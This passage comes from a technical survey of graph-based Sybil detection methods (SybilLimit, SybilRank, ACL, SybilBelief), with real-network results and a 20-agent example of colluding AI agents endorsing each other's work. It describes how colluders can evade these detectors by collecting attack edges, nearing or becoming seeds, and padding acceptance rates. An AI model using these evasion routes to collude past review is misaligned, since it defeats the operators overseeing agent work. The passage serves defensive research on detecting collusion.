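To pick a random link, a node runs a short walk and takes the last link it crosses. If the honest region mixes fast, O(log n) steps are enough to make every honest link about equally likely. Two honest nodes therefore sample from the same pool and usually find a match. If the Sybils had no attack edges, their samples would come from a separate pool and could never match an honest node's. Sampling links instead of nodes helps because a long enough walk ends on every link equally often, even if some nodes have many more links than others.

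Some Sybil walks cross attack edges and end in the honest region, and Sybils may lie about where their walks went. SybilLimit limits the damage by having each node randomly assign a different outgoing link to each incoming link in advance, and use the same assignment for every walk. Two walks that enter the honest region through the same attack edge therefore follow the same path from then on, and can differ only in how many steps they have left. If walks have w steps, Sybils can reach at most w different end links per attack edge, and each end link has room for one registered identity.

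The nodes repeat this r times with fresh routing tables, where r is about √m. With g attack edges, the Sybils get at most g w r places to register. The honest node doing the checking has r end links of its own, each nearly random among the 2m possibilities (SybilLimit counts the two directions of a link separately). The expected number of matches is therefore at most about

r × (g w r) / (2m) = g w / 2 when r = √m.

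Since w is O(log n), this comes to O(log n) accepted Sybils per attack edge, however many Sybils the attacker invents.

That calculation leaves out the checking node's own walks that cross into the Sybil region. The attacker controls where those walks end and could use them to match any number of Sybils. SybilLimit therefore caps the number of nodes that any one end link can help admit. In the experiments, the cap was four times the average number or four times log r, whichever was larger. Yu and colleagues proved that, with this cap, the number of Sybils admitted remains O(log n) per attack edge.

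The full guarantee requires a fast-mixing honest region and a number of attack edges that grows more slowly than n / log n. Nearly every honest node then, with high probability, accepts nearly all the other honest nodes and at most O(log n) Sybils per attack edge. The guarantee does not cover a small fraction of honest nodes, mostly those near the attack edges. Yu points out that a node with ten neighbours, nine of them Sybils, has little chance of telling whether it belongs to the honest region or the Sybil region.

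SybilGuard uses one long walk per node, of order √n log n steps, and one node accepts another if their walks cross. Its guarantee is much weaker than SybilLimit's, because each attack edge can let in as many Sybils as the walk has steps. A long walk is also more likely to cross an attack edge, so the guarantee fails once the number of attack edges reaches the order of √n / log n. On a synthetic network of a million nodes, SybilGuard needed walks of 1,906 steps and so accepted about 1,900 Sybils per attack edge, while SybilLimit accepted about 10. For accepted Sybils to outnumber honest users there, an attacker would need some 500 links to honest users under SybilGuard and nearly 100,000 under SybilLimit. On real networks, SybilLimit accepted about 10 Sybils per attack edge for the social sites Friendster and LiveJournal, and about 20 for DBLP, a network of researchers linked by joint papers.

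Yu and colleagues show that an attacker can attach a small cluster of Sybils to each of g honest nodes, with one link per cluster, and the graph will still mix in O(log n) steps. Any method that relies on mixing time alone therefore has to accept some number of Sybils per attack edge.

SybilLimit's guarantee is too loose to protect small groups of agents. At 10 accepted Sybils per attack edge, two attack edges would let in 20 Sybils, and the 20-agent graph has only six colluders. The guarantee protects a large system from large numbers of easily created identities, but it gives no protection against a ring of six, even though such a ring may be easy to see in a particular graph.

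### SybilRank

An operator that holds the whole endorsement graph can do without the routing tables and the comparisons between nodes. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, designed SybilRank for companies in this position. It calculates how likely a short walk from a set of trusted nodes is to end at each node, and ranks the nodes accordingly:

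1. Choose some nodes known to be honest as trusted seeds, and divide a fixed amount of trust equally among them.
2. In each round, let every node give away all its trust in equal parts to its neighbours and keep what it receives from them. If deg(u) is the number of links u has, the trust at node v after round i is Tᵢ(v) = Σ Tᵢ₋₁(u) / deg(u), summed over the neighbours u of v.
3. Stop after O(log n) rounds.
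4. Divide each node's trust by its link count and rank the nodes by the result. The suspects are at the bottom.

The last step uses division because trust builds up wherever there are many links. Without it, honest agents with few endorsements would fall to the bottom of the ranking and colluders with many links would rise.

Suppose the seeds in the 20-agent graph are honest agents without attack edges and start with 100 units of trust in total. Suppose also that the two attack edges lead to opposite sides of the ring and that, as before, their honest ends are not linked to each other and share no honest neighbour. The graph has 100 link ends, so every agent would have a score of exactly 1 if the process ran forever. The table gives each region's total trust divided by its volume.

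| Rounds | Trust held by colluders | Colluders' average score | Honest agents' average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 0.36 | 1.10 |
| 8 | 8.7 | 0.62 | 1.06 |
| 20 | 13.0 | 0.93 | 1.01 |
| No limit | 14.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

After four rounds, which is about log₂ 20, the honest agents' score is three times the colluders'. After 20 rounds the two are almost equal, because trust has leaked through the attack edges. In the long run a node's trust depends only on its link count, so dividing by the link count makes all scores equal. Cao and colleagues give a nine-node example in which all five honest nodes outrank all four Sybils after four rounds, but the scores take more than 50 rounds to become equal.

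Stopping too early is also a mistake. With a single seed, only the seed's six neighbours have any trust after one round. The other eight honest agents, including the seed itself, have none, and neither do the colluders. The right time to stop is after trust has spread through the honest region but before it has spread through the whole graph. Some other methods, such as personalised PageRank, keep sending the walk back to the seed instead of stopping early.

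SybilRank also guarantees that only O(log n) Sybils per attack edge rank above honest nodes, provided the honest region mixes fast and the attack edges are placed at random. The bound holds because a colluder needs a certain amount of trust per link to match an honest agent, and only a limited amount has crossed the attack edges. After four rounds in the example, the colluders hold 5.0 units in total. A colluder with two links needs about 2.2 units to reach the honest average, so at most two colluders could reach it, however the ring divides the trust.

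SybilRank worked well in practice, at least on one social network. Cao and colleagues ran it on Tuenti, a Spanish site with 11 million users. Nearly all of the 50,000 lowest-ranked accounts were fake, as were about 90% of the lowest 200,000. By comparison, only about 5% of the accounts that users had reported were fake. In simulations, SybilRank became less accurate as attack edges increased. With 10,000 honest Facebook users, 5,000 Sybils and 1,500 attack edges, it ranked a random honest user above a random Sybil 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

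Computing time is unlikely to be an obstacle to using the method on agents. Processing a synthetic graph of 160 million nodes took under 33 hours on 11 rented machines.

### Why some agents must be trusted in advance

A cut does not show which of its two sides is honest. Suspecting the smaller side, as one might in the 20-agent graph, is unreliable because an attacker that can create identities freely can make its side as large as it likes. It could even copy the honest region link for link, as in the attack that Alvisi and colleagues considered, leaving the detector with two identical halves joined by a few links. Yu explains that a detector can resolve this by starting from a node known to be honest and treating that node's side as the honest one. In SybilLimit, every honest node is its own starting point, while SybilRank starts from the seeds.

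Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric reputation rule can resist Sybils, except a useless one that gives everyone the same score. A rule is symmetric if a node's score depends only on the pattern of links and not on which node it is. Counting the endorsements an agent has received is one example. To defeat such a rule, an attacker can duplicate the whole graph. The copy of the highest-scoring node then occupies the same position as the original, and a symmetric rule has to give both the same score, so the attacker now owns a top-scoring identity.

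Scoring rules that give up symmetry can resist Sybils, depending on how "resistance" is defined. In Cheng and Friedman's sense, as summarised by Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, no Sybil may score higher than the attacker's own identity or overtake a node that was previously ahead of the attacker. One rule meets this standard by scoring each node by the maximum flow to it from the node doing the scoring, which is how much could pass through the links between them at once. But Stannat and colleagues point out that an attacker can still create any number of Sybils with decent scores. If agents vote, many identities with ordinary scores may be all an attacker needs, so SybilLimit's limit on the number of accepted Sybils is more useful there.

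A colluder chosen as a seed can do serious harm. Cao and colleagues argue that using many seeds makes SybilRank robust, because one wrong choice misplaces only a small part of the trust. Gong, Frank and Mittal (2013) disagree in *SybilBelief*, describing both SybilLimit and SybilRank as not resilient to wrong labels. They are right about small graphs. Suppose that one of five seeds in the 20-agent graph is a colluder, the other four are honest, and none of the five has an attack edge. A fifth of the trust then starts inside the ring, which is more than the 14% the ring would hold in the long run. After four rounds, the colluders' average score is 1.26 and the honest agents' is 0.96, so the ranking favors the colluders. One colluder among 100 seeds would have a much smaller effect.

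Attackers may also try to get close to the seeds. SybilRank's guarantee assumes that they place attack edges at random, but an attacker that knows the seeds has no reason to do so. SybilLimit's guarantee allows any placement, because an attacker with a limited number of links cannot be near every honest node. Yu warns that this protection disappears if everyone adopts the judgments of a few trusted nodes. An operator of AI agents is likely to rely on a few trusted nodes in this way, so it should use many seeds and hide their identities from the agents.

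### Where the argument uses its other assumptions

Both guarantees require few attack edges. With g attack edges and walks of order log n steps, the chance that a walk escapes is at most of order g log n / n, and this bound goes to zero only if g grows more slowly than n / log n. The same condition keeps the number of accepted Sybils, which is of order g log n, small compared with the number of honest nodes. The condition limits how fast g can grow as n increases, so it gives no exact threshold for a team of 20 or even 2,000 agents.

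Attack edges should be few because they are hard to form, since each one requires a separate relationship with an honest user. SybilLimit enforces this by having each pair of linked users agree on a secret key outside the system. Yu considers ordinary Facebook friendships too weak because people accept friends they have never met. Gong and colleagues express the requirement as homophily, meaning that linked nodes tend to be of the same kind. They also count a compromised honest node as a Sybil, which can add many attack edges. If one honest agent without an attack edge joined the ring in the 20-agent graph, its six honest links would become attack edges. The cut would grow from 2 to 8, the volume from 14 to 20, and the conductance from 0.14 to 0.40.

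For endorsements, the assumption that colluders have few links to honest agents conflicts with the need for a well-connected honest region. If every approval makes a link, a colluder can get links to honest agents by submitting decent work. These links are much harder to get if only approvals beyond what assignment, leniency and quality explain count, because honest agents seldom favour anyone. But then honest agents seldom have links to each other either, so trust has no connected honest region to spread through. A builder who wants to use SybilRank therefore has to keep the ordinary links among honest agents and treat excess approvals as separate evidence or as extra weight.

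A fast-mixing honest region lets honest agents recognise each other. In SybilLimit, it makes the end links of short walks nearly random, so two honest agents' samples overlap. In SybilRank, it spreads trust evenly before much of it leaks out. The assumption of fast mixing fails if the 14 honest agents are the two separate teams of seven described earlier. If each team has one attack edge and all the seeds are in one team, trust can reach the other team only through the colluders, so its seven honest agents rank below the ring.

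Cao and colleagues deal with this by spreading the seeds out. They run a standard community-detection algorithm, then inspect a few random members of each large community and use those who pass as seeds. About 100 inspections were enough for all of Tuenti. In the example, one seed in each team would stop the second team from depending on the colluders for its trust.

The guarantees weaken gradually as mixing slows. Yu shows that, for a mixing time of t steps, SybilLimit accepts O(t) Sybils per attack edge, as long as the number of attack edges grows more slowly than n / t. The operator can use shorter walks to let in fewer Sybils, but then more honest nodes are rejected. SybilRank requires only that the honest region mixes faster than the whole graph. Yu and colleagues found that 10 steps were enough for SybilLimit on Friendster and LiveJournal, with about 900,000 users each, and 15 on DBLP.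 But they had first removed users with fewer than five links, and later studies that kept those users measured slower mixing.

Finally, the proofs apply only to a single, fixed graph. SybilLimit can update its routing tables as people gain and lose links, but its limit on accepted Sybils applies to one graph at a time. An attacker that keeps replacing its links and identities could get a new batch accepted in each version of the graph, so the total over a year could far exceed the limit. An endorsement graph of agents changes constantly, because every review can add a link. If old links never expire, colluders can slowly collect attack edges until their group no longer stands out. If links expire quickly, the honest region may become too sparse to mix.

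## Why detection fails when colluders have many links to honest agents

Conductance-based detectors depend on colluders having few links to honest agents, known as attack edges. In the example network of 20 agents, six colluders in a ring had two attack edges, and their conductance, the share of their link ends that lead out of the group, was 0.14. If they had 30 attack edges instead, each colluder could have five honest neighbours as well as its two in the ring. The group would then have 6 × 2 + 30 = 42 link ends, and its conductance would be 30 / 42, or about 0.71.

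A random group of six honest agents has almost the same conductance as the six colluders, so conductance does not distinguish the two groups. The honest agents have 84 link ends from links to each other and 30 from attack edges, a total of 114, so six of them have 48.9 on average. About 13.8 of those belong to links inside the group, so the conductance is 1 − 13.8 / 48.9, or about 0.72.

The signal fades gradually as the colluders gain attack edges:

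| Attack edges | Colluders' conductance | Six random honest agents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| 6 (one per colluder) | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| 12 (two per colluder) | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 18 (three per colluder) | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 30 (five per colluder) | 0.71 | 0.72 |

Colluders can escape detection well before the two columns are equal, because the honest figures are averages and some honest groups fall below them. With 12 attack edges, the colluders have a conductance of 0.50. Six honest agents that happen to have ten links among themselves, instead of the usual seven, have a conductance of about 0.51, so the colluders no longer stand out.

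Colluders can avoid detection even if they are less well connected to honest agents than honest agents are to each other. Thirty attack edges link 36% of the 84 possible pairs of a colluder and an honest agent, while 46% of honest pairs are linked. Five lenient honest agents could supply all 30 attack edges by exchanging endorsements with all six colluders, even if the other nine honest agents never endorsed a colluder. Conductance would still be 0.71, because it depends on the number of links and not on which honest agents have them.

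SybilRank, which spreads trust along links from known honest agents, fails for the same reason. Suppose trust starts out spread across the honest agents in proportion to their link counts. With two attack edges, one round moves only 2.3% of it to the colluders. With 30, one round moves 26%, because 30 of the honest agents' 114 link ends lead to colluders. In the long run the colluders would hold 27%, since they have 42 of the 156 link ends in the whole graph. They get nearly all of that in the first round, so stopping early, which SybilRank relies on, no longer helps.

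### How many attack edges hide a large group

For large graphs, the proof by Alvisi and colleagues puts the number of attack edges needed to hide a Sybil region on the order of φ m log(1/φ). With the conductance φ and the number of honest links m of their Facebook graph, this comes to

0.020 × 816,886 × ln(50) ≈ 64,000 attack edges,

or about 8% of the number of honest links. The graph has 63,392 users with 26 friends each on average, so the attacker needs about one fake friendship per honest user.

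This number is only a rough guide. *Communities, Random Walks, and Social Sybil Defense*, by Alvisi, Clement and colleagues, has a longer version of the proof that uses the honest region's volume, 2m, instead of m, which doubles the number to 128,000. Both versions leave out constant factors and guarantee only that the conductance stays within a constant factor of its original value. They also assume that attack edges land at random, with a higher probability of landing on users who have many friends.

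In the simulations described earlier, the attacker attaches an exact copy of the honest region. With m honest links and g attack edges, each half has a volume of 2m + g, so the boundary between honest users and Sybils has a conductance of g / (2m + g). For the weak attack on Facebook, with 8,119 attack edges, that is 0.005, and the estimated conductance of the whole graph fell to the same value. For the strong attack, with 81,434, the boundary's conductance is 0.047, but the estimate for the whole graph was only 0.020, the same as before the attack. Some other group in the graph was therefore more closed off than the Sybils. By the same formula, the boundary's conductance reaches 0.020 at about 33,000 attack edges, equal to 4% of the number of honest links. Beyond that point, the boundary itself no longer causes a drop that a detector could notice.

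The return to exactly 0.020 was partly luck. When Alvisi and colleagues repeated the strong attack 20 times, the estimate averaged 0.031, so the graph looked better connected than it had without Sybils. In eight of the nine networks in the longer study, the strong attack left the estimate at or above its original level. In two of them, the estimate was higher than the conductance of the boundary, so the search had missed the boundary.

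A detector can't treat a suspicious rise in conductance as a sign of collusion, because the attacker controls the Sybil region and can lower the whole graph's conductance at will by creating a bottleneck among its own nodes.

Even a weak attack can go unnoticed if the honest region already has a bottleneck. In a network of Enron emails, the estimate was 0.005 both before and after the weak attack.

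Detectors fail at similar levels of attack. *SybilFrame* joined two copies of a smaller Facebook graph, each with 4,039 users and 88,234 links, by adding attack edges between them at random. With more than 3,000 attack edges, equivalent to 3.4% of the honest links, SybilLimit accepted every Sybil as honest. SybilBelief, which estimates each node's probability of being honest from its neighbours, labelled fewer than half of the nodes correctly.

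### Sybils on RenRen, Twitter and Tuenti

Attackers on real social networks have often obtained far more links than this. Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2011), in *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, studied 667,723 fake accounts that RenRen, a Chinese social network with 120 million users, had caught and banned. Only 20% of them were friends with even one other Sybil. The largest connected group contained 63,541 Sybils, which had 134,941 links to each other and 9,848,881 to honest users, or about 155 honest friends each. Its conductance was

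9,848,881 / (2 × 134,941 + 9,848,881) ≈ 0.97,

close to the maximum of 1. All 7,094 connected groups of Sybils had more links to honest users than to each other.

Honest RenRen users accepted 26% of the friend requests from a sample of 1,000 fake accounts, compared with 79% of requests from normal users. But a program can keep sending requests, and at that rate about 600 are enough to collect 155 friends. The attackers' software also looked for popular users, who are less careful about strangers, and 77% of the fake accounts presented themselves as women, compared with 47% of all RenRen users.

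Most of the links between Sybils were accidents. Yang and colleagues found these links scattered at random through each account's history. If attackers had made them on purpose, so that their accounts looked genuine, the links should have come first, before the requests to strangers. They probably formed because a Sybil with many friends looks popular, so another attacker's software sends it a request, and Sybils accept nearly every request they get.

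These numbers describe only the Sybils that RenRen caught. About 100,000 of those Sybils came from a detector that looked, among other things, for accounts whose friends were rarely friends with each other. Tightly linked Sybils were more likely to escape it, so the sample may exaggerate how isolated Sybils are from each other. But RenRen had found the other 560,000 by older methods. The gap between 135,000 internal links and nearly ten million attack edges is also too large for this bias to explain easily.

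The pattern on Twitter was similar. *SybilFrame* analysed a network of 21 million accounts, counting only pairs that followed each other, and treated the 145,156 accounts that Twitter had suspended as Sybils. They had 18,414,469 attack edges, or about 127 honest neighbours each. About half had no links to other Sybils. Another 45% belonged to a single connected group, whose members had an average of 28 links to each other, compared with 22 among honest accounts. Detectors are designed to find dense clusters like this one, but the Sybils' attack edges far outnumbered the links among them, so the conductance of all the Sybils together was about 0.91.

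On Twitter, about 90% of the attack edges led to 3% of the honest accounts, probably celebrities and others who follow back anyone who follows them. About nine in ten honest accounts had no Sybil neighbours. The assumption that honest users are hard to befriend was therefore true of most people on Twitter but failed for the network as a whole.

Some of those attack edges may have joined two Sybils, because Twitter had not suspended every fake account. When the researchers inspected the 100 accounts that their own method ranked most suspicious, 29 were still active, and 24 of those looked fake. But two existing detectors did very badly on the same labels. SybilBelief classified every account as a Sybil. The 1,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked lowest included about 16 of the suspended ones, while a random selection would have included seven.

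Links among the fake accounts on Tuenti may explain why SybilRank worked on that Spanish network, where nearly all of the 50,000 accounts it ranked lowest were fake. Cao and colleagues found that Tuenti's fakes were rarely isolated. The lowest-ranked 50,000 included three large groups of accounts linked in a simple tree-like pattern, which suggests that software had created them in bulk. Unlike RenRen, which was open to everyone, Tuenti also admitted new users by invitation only, so every fake account started with a link to its inviter, and an attacker who invited his own accounts linked them together automatically.

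Even on Tuenti, SybilRank worked only for fake accounts that had befriended few real users. Just above the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts, the share of fakes fell from about 90% to about 50% and then 10%. Cao and colleagues attribute the drop to fake accounts that ranked higher because they had befriended many real users. Tuenti did not allow them to publish an estimate of how many fakes SybilRank missed, so SybilRank's high precision at the bottom of the list doesn't show that it caught most of them.

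SybilRank did worse in a later test on Tuenti. *Íntegro* (Boshmaf, Logothetis and colleagues, 2015) reports that only 43% of the 20,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked lowest were fake, compared with 95% for the paper's own method, which does not assume that attack edges are rare. Fake accounts may have had more friends by then, or the two tests may have differed in other ways. The paper also reports that an attacker could buy connections to 1,000 users for $26 or less.

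### When each Sybil has its own links to honest users

In *Sybil Detection Using Latent Network Structure*, Schonebeck, Snook and Yu call what happened on RenRen a periphery attack, meaning that the Sybils link mostly to honest nodes instead of to each other. SybilLimit caps the number of Sybils accepted per attack edge, which is useless against this attack because there are more attack edges than Sybils. On two large social networks, SybilLimit limited accepted Sybils to about 10 per attack edge. At that rate, the 9.8 million attack edges of RenRen's largest group would allow 98 million Sybils, but the group had only 63,541.

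Alvisi and colleagues tested detectors by simulating a RenRen-style attack on their Facebook graph, with isolated Sybils that each had many honest friends. They measured the probability that a detector ranks a random honest user above a random Sybil, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

| Method | How it judges a node | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper | A later alternative to SybilLimit that samples nodes | 0.49 |
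| SybilLimit | Short random walks that end on the same link | 0.45 |
| SybilGuard | Long random walks that cross | 0.44 |
| ACL | Random walks that keep returning to a trusted node | 0.37 |
| Mislove's algorithm | Growing a group by adding the neighbour that gives the lowest conductance | 0.34 |

All five methods did worse than guessing, and the bottom two did much worse. The likely reason is that a Sybil with dozens of honest friends is better connected to the honest region than a real user with only two or three. A method that treats good connections as a sign of honesty will therefore rank that Sybil higher.

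The arrangement of attack edges matters as well as their number. In another simulation on the same Facebook graph, ACL and Mislove's algorithm were almost perfect against 10,000 Sybils with 50,000 attack edges, about six times as many edges as in the weak attack. The attacker had taken over some honest accounts, whose existing friendships became the attack edges, and then added new Sybils. These linked only to accounts within the Sybil region, so they were still behind a bottleneck. A builder who tests a detector only on attacks like this one will get a misleadingly good result.

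Colluding agents can't copy the RenRen attack completely. A spammer's fake accounts don't need links to each other, but colluding agents need each other's approval to get bad work through, so they must have some internal links. The ring in the 20-agent graph kept all six of its internal links, but 30 attack edges still hid it.

### Honest groups that look like colluders

Detectors also make the opposite mistake and flag honest groups that have few outside links. *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* (Viswanath, Post and colleagues, 2010) showed why this is hard to avoid. It compared four methods, SybilGuard, SybilLimit, SybilInfer and SumUp, on a synthetic network made up of two honest communities of 256 nodes joined by a few links. Given a trusted node in one community, all four ranked nearly all of that community above the other. Their rankings within each community had little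 in common. So the methods were detecting the trusted node's community and treating every node outside it as suspect.

In a second experiment, Viswanath and colleagues tested how much community structure makes detection fail. They started with a network of 512 honest nodes and about 3,900 links, then gradually replaced links between its two halves with links inside each half, until only five links joined the halves. Each node kept the same number of links. At each stage, they attached 256 Sybils with 40 attack edges. All four detection methods did well at first, but their accuracy fell nearly to the level of guessing as the halves separated. The attack was the same throughout, so the change in the honest network's structure caused the failure.

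The same trend appeared in eight real networks, including Facebook, email and scientific co-author networks. Viswanath and colleagues measured community structure by modularity, which compares the number of links inside groups with the number expected by chance. Across the networks, the correlation between modularity and detection accuracy was −0.81. This is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment because the networks also differed in size and density. The attack was also fairly strong, with attack edges equal to 5% of the honest links, which may have caused some of the errors.

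An attacker can make the Sybils look like one more community. If honest communities have only a few links to each other, the Sybils need only a few links to honest nodes. Viswanath and colleagues found that such links do the most damage when the attacker places them close to the trusted node.

The two kinds of error can occur together. Suppose the 14 honest agents are the two separate teams of seven described earlier, and the colluders have 30 attack edges, 15 to each team. Each team then has a volume of 7 × 6 + 15 = 57 and a conductance of 15 / 57, or 0.26, while the colluders' conductance is still 0.71. A detector that flags the most closed group will choose an honest team, and an operator who acts on that result will investigate seven honest agents instead of the colluders.

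Honest individuals with few links cause a similar problem. A node with one or two links slows down the mixing of the whole graph, because random walks rarely reach it. SybilLimit therefore removes every node with fewer than five links before it starts, and repeats this until none are left, since each removal takes links away from other nodes. Alvisi and colleagues counted what remained of four networks:

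| Network | Nodes before | Nodes after | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 63,392 | 40,757 | 36% |
| DBLP (co-authors) | 718,115 | 191,172 | 73% |
| Epinions (product reviewers) | 26,588 | 5,624 | 79% |
| Wiki-Talk (Wikipedia editors) | 92,117 | 13,069 | 86% |

Removing users made the graphs better connected. Wiki-Talk's estimated conductance rose from 0.047 to 0.333, and SybilLimit then detected Sybils there very accurately. But all of these networks were supposed to consist of honest users, and SybilLimit in effect treats the removed users as Sybils. On Wiki-Talk, this wrongly flags six out of seven users before detection begins. On DBLP, SybilLimit performed poorly even after the removal.

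Treating the removed nodes as honest isn't safe either. As *SybilFrame* points out, an attacker could then create any number of Sybils with four links each, and the detector would never examine them. Schonebeck and colleagues doubt that any method can use the pattern of links alone to tell the Sybils in a periphery attack from honest nodes at the edge of a network, because both have few links and belong to no community.

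On an endorsement graph, the agents with few links are mostly new ones and specialists that few others can review. Removing them can also make a detector look better than it is. In the original 20-agent graph, with two attack edges, every colluder has two or three links and every honest agent has at least six. Removing agents with fewer than five links would delete the entire ring and no honest agents, which would look like perfect detection. With 30 attack edges, each colluder has seven links, so the same cutoff would remove none of them.

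## Detection methods that allow for many links to honest agents

Conductance-based detectors fail when colluders collect many attack edges. To address this, some researchers certify only the community around a trusted node. Others count rejected requests, add evidence about individual accounts, or assume that colluders can link freely to some honest nodes but not to most.

### Certifying one community

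Alvisi and colleagues argue that a detector should start from a trusted seed and produce a whitelist of nodes certified as honest, without classifying the rest. This is enough for a recommendation system, as long as the whitelisted users are a representative sample, but not for a spam filter, which has to deal with every account.

The whitelist covers the seed's community, a well-connected set S of honest nodes. If S has a mixing time of τ steps, the number of links between S and the rest of the graph must be small compared with |S| / τ. This limit applies only to S, so other honest communities need not be connected to each other and can have any number of links to Sybils.

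The algorithm, ACL, is named after Andersen, Chung and Lang, who designed it to find communities in graphs. It uses a random walk called personalised PageRank. At each step, the walk jumps back to the seed with probability α and otherwise moves to a random neighbour. It averages 1/α steps between jumps, so it spends most of its time near the seed. If π(u) is the share of its time that the walk spends at node u in the long run, and deg(u) is the node's link count, the node's score is

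t(u) = π(u) / deg(u).

The division serves the same purpose as in SybilRank. The jumps make SybilRank's early stopping unnecessary, because with them ACL's scores still favour the area around the seed after they settle.

The 20-agent example shows what such a ranking can and can't do. Suppose the 14 honest agents form two separate teams of seven, and the six colluders form a ring with one attack edge to each team, from opposite sides of the ring. The seed is a member of one team who has no attack edge, and α is 0.1.

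| Agents | Score × 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Seed | 34 |
| Rest of the seed's team | 18 to 20 |
| Colluders | 2.2 to 8.7 |
| Other honest team | 0.3 to 0.5 |

The top seven agents are the seed's team, so a whitelist of seven would contain no colluders. But the other honest team ranks below every colluder, so an operator who treated the lowest-ranked agents as suspects would start with seven honest ones.

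Alvisi and colleagues proved a guarantee for graphs in which link counts follow a power law, meaning that a few nodes have very many links and most have few. If α is 1/(10τ), then for any small ε, all but a share ε of the nodes in S are good seeds. For a good seed, members of S fill almost all of the first |S| places in the ranking. The operator still has to decide where to cut the list, because the size of S is usually unknown.

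Bad seeds are mostly nodes at the edge of the Sybil region. Walks from them enter that region, where the attacker decides which way they go. Merging the rankings from several seeds worked for SybilRank on Tuenti, but it has no proven guarantee because one bad seed could lift a group of Sybils to the top of the merged list.

ACL is fast because it doesn't process the whole graph. It puts one unit of trust on the seed and passes it from node to node until the amount each node has left to pass on is negligible, so distant nodes receive none. The running time depends on α and the required precision, but not on the size of the graph.

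In tests on the Facebook graph where the Sybils were a copy of the honest region, ACL was about as accurate with roughly 41,000 attack edges as SybilLimit was with 8,000. It also did well on all four test networks without first removing users with few links.

But ACL fails if Sybils have many links into the seed's own community. In the RenRen-style attack that Alvisi and colleagues simulated, ACL did worse than guessing. It also does worse in the 20-agent example when there are 15 attack edges to each team, spread evenly. The colluders' average score then rises from about a quarter of the seed team's to about 60%.

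### Counting rejected requests

A friendship graph omits rejected friend requests, which are important evidence. Yang and colleagues used these rejections to detect Sybils on RenRen. Friend requests from 1,000 Sybils were accepted 26% of the time, compared with 79% for 1,000 normal accounts. Volunteers had checked both groups by hand.

The Sybils' friends were also rarely friends with each other. Among each account's first 50 friends, the clustering coefficient (the share of pairs who are friends) averaged 0.0386 for normal users and 0.0006 for Sybils.

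A simple rule caught 98.7% of the Sybils and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the normal users. It flagged an account if fewer than half of its requests were accepted, its clustering coefficient was below 0.01, and it met a third condition on how often it sent requests. A more complex machine-learning classifier did about equally well, catching 99.0% of the Sybils and wrongly flagging 0.7% of the normal users.

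Alvisi and colleagues leave out the third condition when they cite this result, so the figures don't show how well acceptance and clustering work without it. The printed formula also requires a request frequency below 20, while the surrounding text treats frequencies above 20 as the sign of a Sybil. Request frequency is strong evidence by itself. Flagging accounts that sent more than 40 requests an hour would have caught about 70% of the Sybils and no normal users.

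An attacker can defeat the acceptance-rate check by having Sybils send requests to other Sybils, which always accept. But the added links among the Sybils make them easier for a conductance-based detector to find, so the check is useful even against an attacker who knows about it.

The number of extra links follows from a short calculation. Suppose honest users accept a Sybil's requests with probability p, and the operator flags accounts whose acceptance rate is below T. To get a attack edges, a Sybil has to send about a/p requests to honest users. If it also sends s requests to other Sybils, its acceptance rate is

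(a + s) / (a/p + s).

For this to be at least T, the number of internal links per attack edge must satisfy

s / a ≥ (T − p) / (p(1 − T)).

For p = 10% and T = 50%, the result is 0.4 / 0.05, or 8. If a Sybil sends ten requests to honest users and eight to other Sybils, one honest user and all eight Sybils accept, so 9 of its 18 requests are accepted, exactly half. If it sent only seven requests to Sybils, 8 of 17 would be accepted, or 47%, and the check would flag the account.

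Alvisi and colleagues give the number of internal links per attack edge as seven, but it should be eight. Their formula gives the ratio of attack edges to internal links as 1/8, which they describe as the share of attack edges among all the Sybil's links. The correct share is one in nine.

A group with r internal links per attack edge has a conductance of 1 / (1 + 2r). The table shows how this limit changes with p when T is 50%.

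| Requests that honest users accept (p) | Internal links needed per attack edge | Highest possible conductance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 0.06 |
| 26% | 1.8 | 0.21 |
| 40% | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 50% or more | 0 | 1 |

At 10%, Sybils that pass the check are easy to find from the graph. At 50%, a Sybil can pass without any internal links, so the limit disappears and the check no longer prevents the attack it was designed for.

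RenRen's Sybils, at 26%, were in between. The largest connected group had 9.8 million attack edges, so it would have needed about 18 million internal links to pass; it had 134,941. Raising T to 70% would increase the requirement from 1.8 internal links per attack edge to 5.6, but it would also flag more honest users, whose average rate is only 79%.

The attacker can also raise p by targeting popular users, as RenRen's attackers did. The calculation assumes that the Sybil sends every request. If an honest user sends one to an attractive fake profile, the attacker gets an attack edge without risking a rejection. Among AI agents, the counterpart of a declined request is rejected work, so p would depend on how good the colluders' work is.

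The clustering check adds much less protection. A Sybil's first 50 friends form 1,225 pairs, so it needs only 13 friendships among them to exceed 0.01. Seven Sybils can achieve this by all befriending each other. Each then has six Sybil friends with 15 friendships among them, and its other 44 friends can be honest users who aren't friends with one another. The group has 21 internal links and 308 attack edges, so its conductance is 308 / 350, or 0.88.

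### Combining the graph with evidence about each account

Acceptance rates and clustering are evidence about a single account. A detector can combine this evidence with the graph instead of checking each separately. Gong and colleagues supplied the mathematics for this in SybilBelief.

SybilBelief treats the graph as a Markov random field, a model in which each node's state depends directly only on its neighbours' states. Let w be the probability that two linked nodes are of the same kind. If a node has h honest neighbours and s Sybil neighbours, then

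odds of being honest = prior odds × (w / (1 − w))^(h − s).

The prior odds come from what the operator knows about the node apart from its links. With w = 0.9, the value used in the paper's experiments, each honest neighbour multiplies the odds by 9 and each Sybil neighbour divides them by 9.

In practice, most of the neighbours' states are unknown too. SybilBelief estimates them all together by loopy belief propagation, in which nodes repeatedly send their neighbours updated estimates. It starts from a few nodes the operator knows to be honest or Sybil. The results are exact on graphs without loops but approximate on real networks, where the estimates may never converge.

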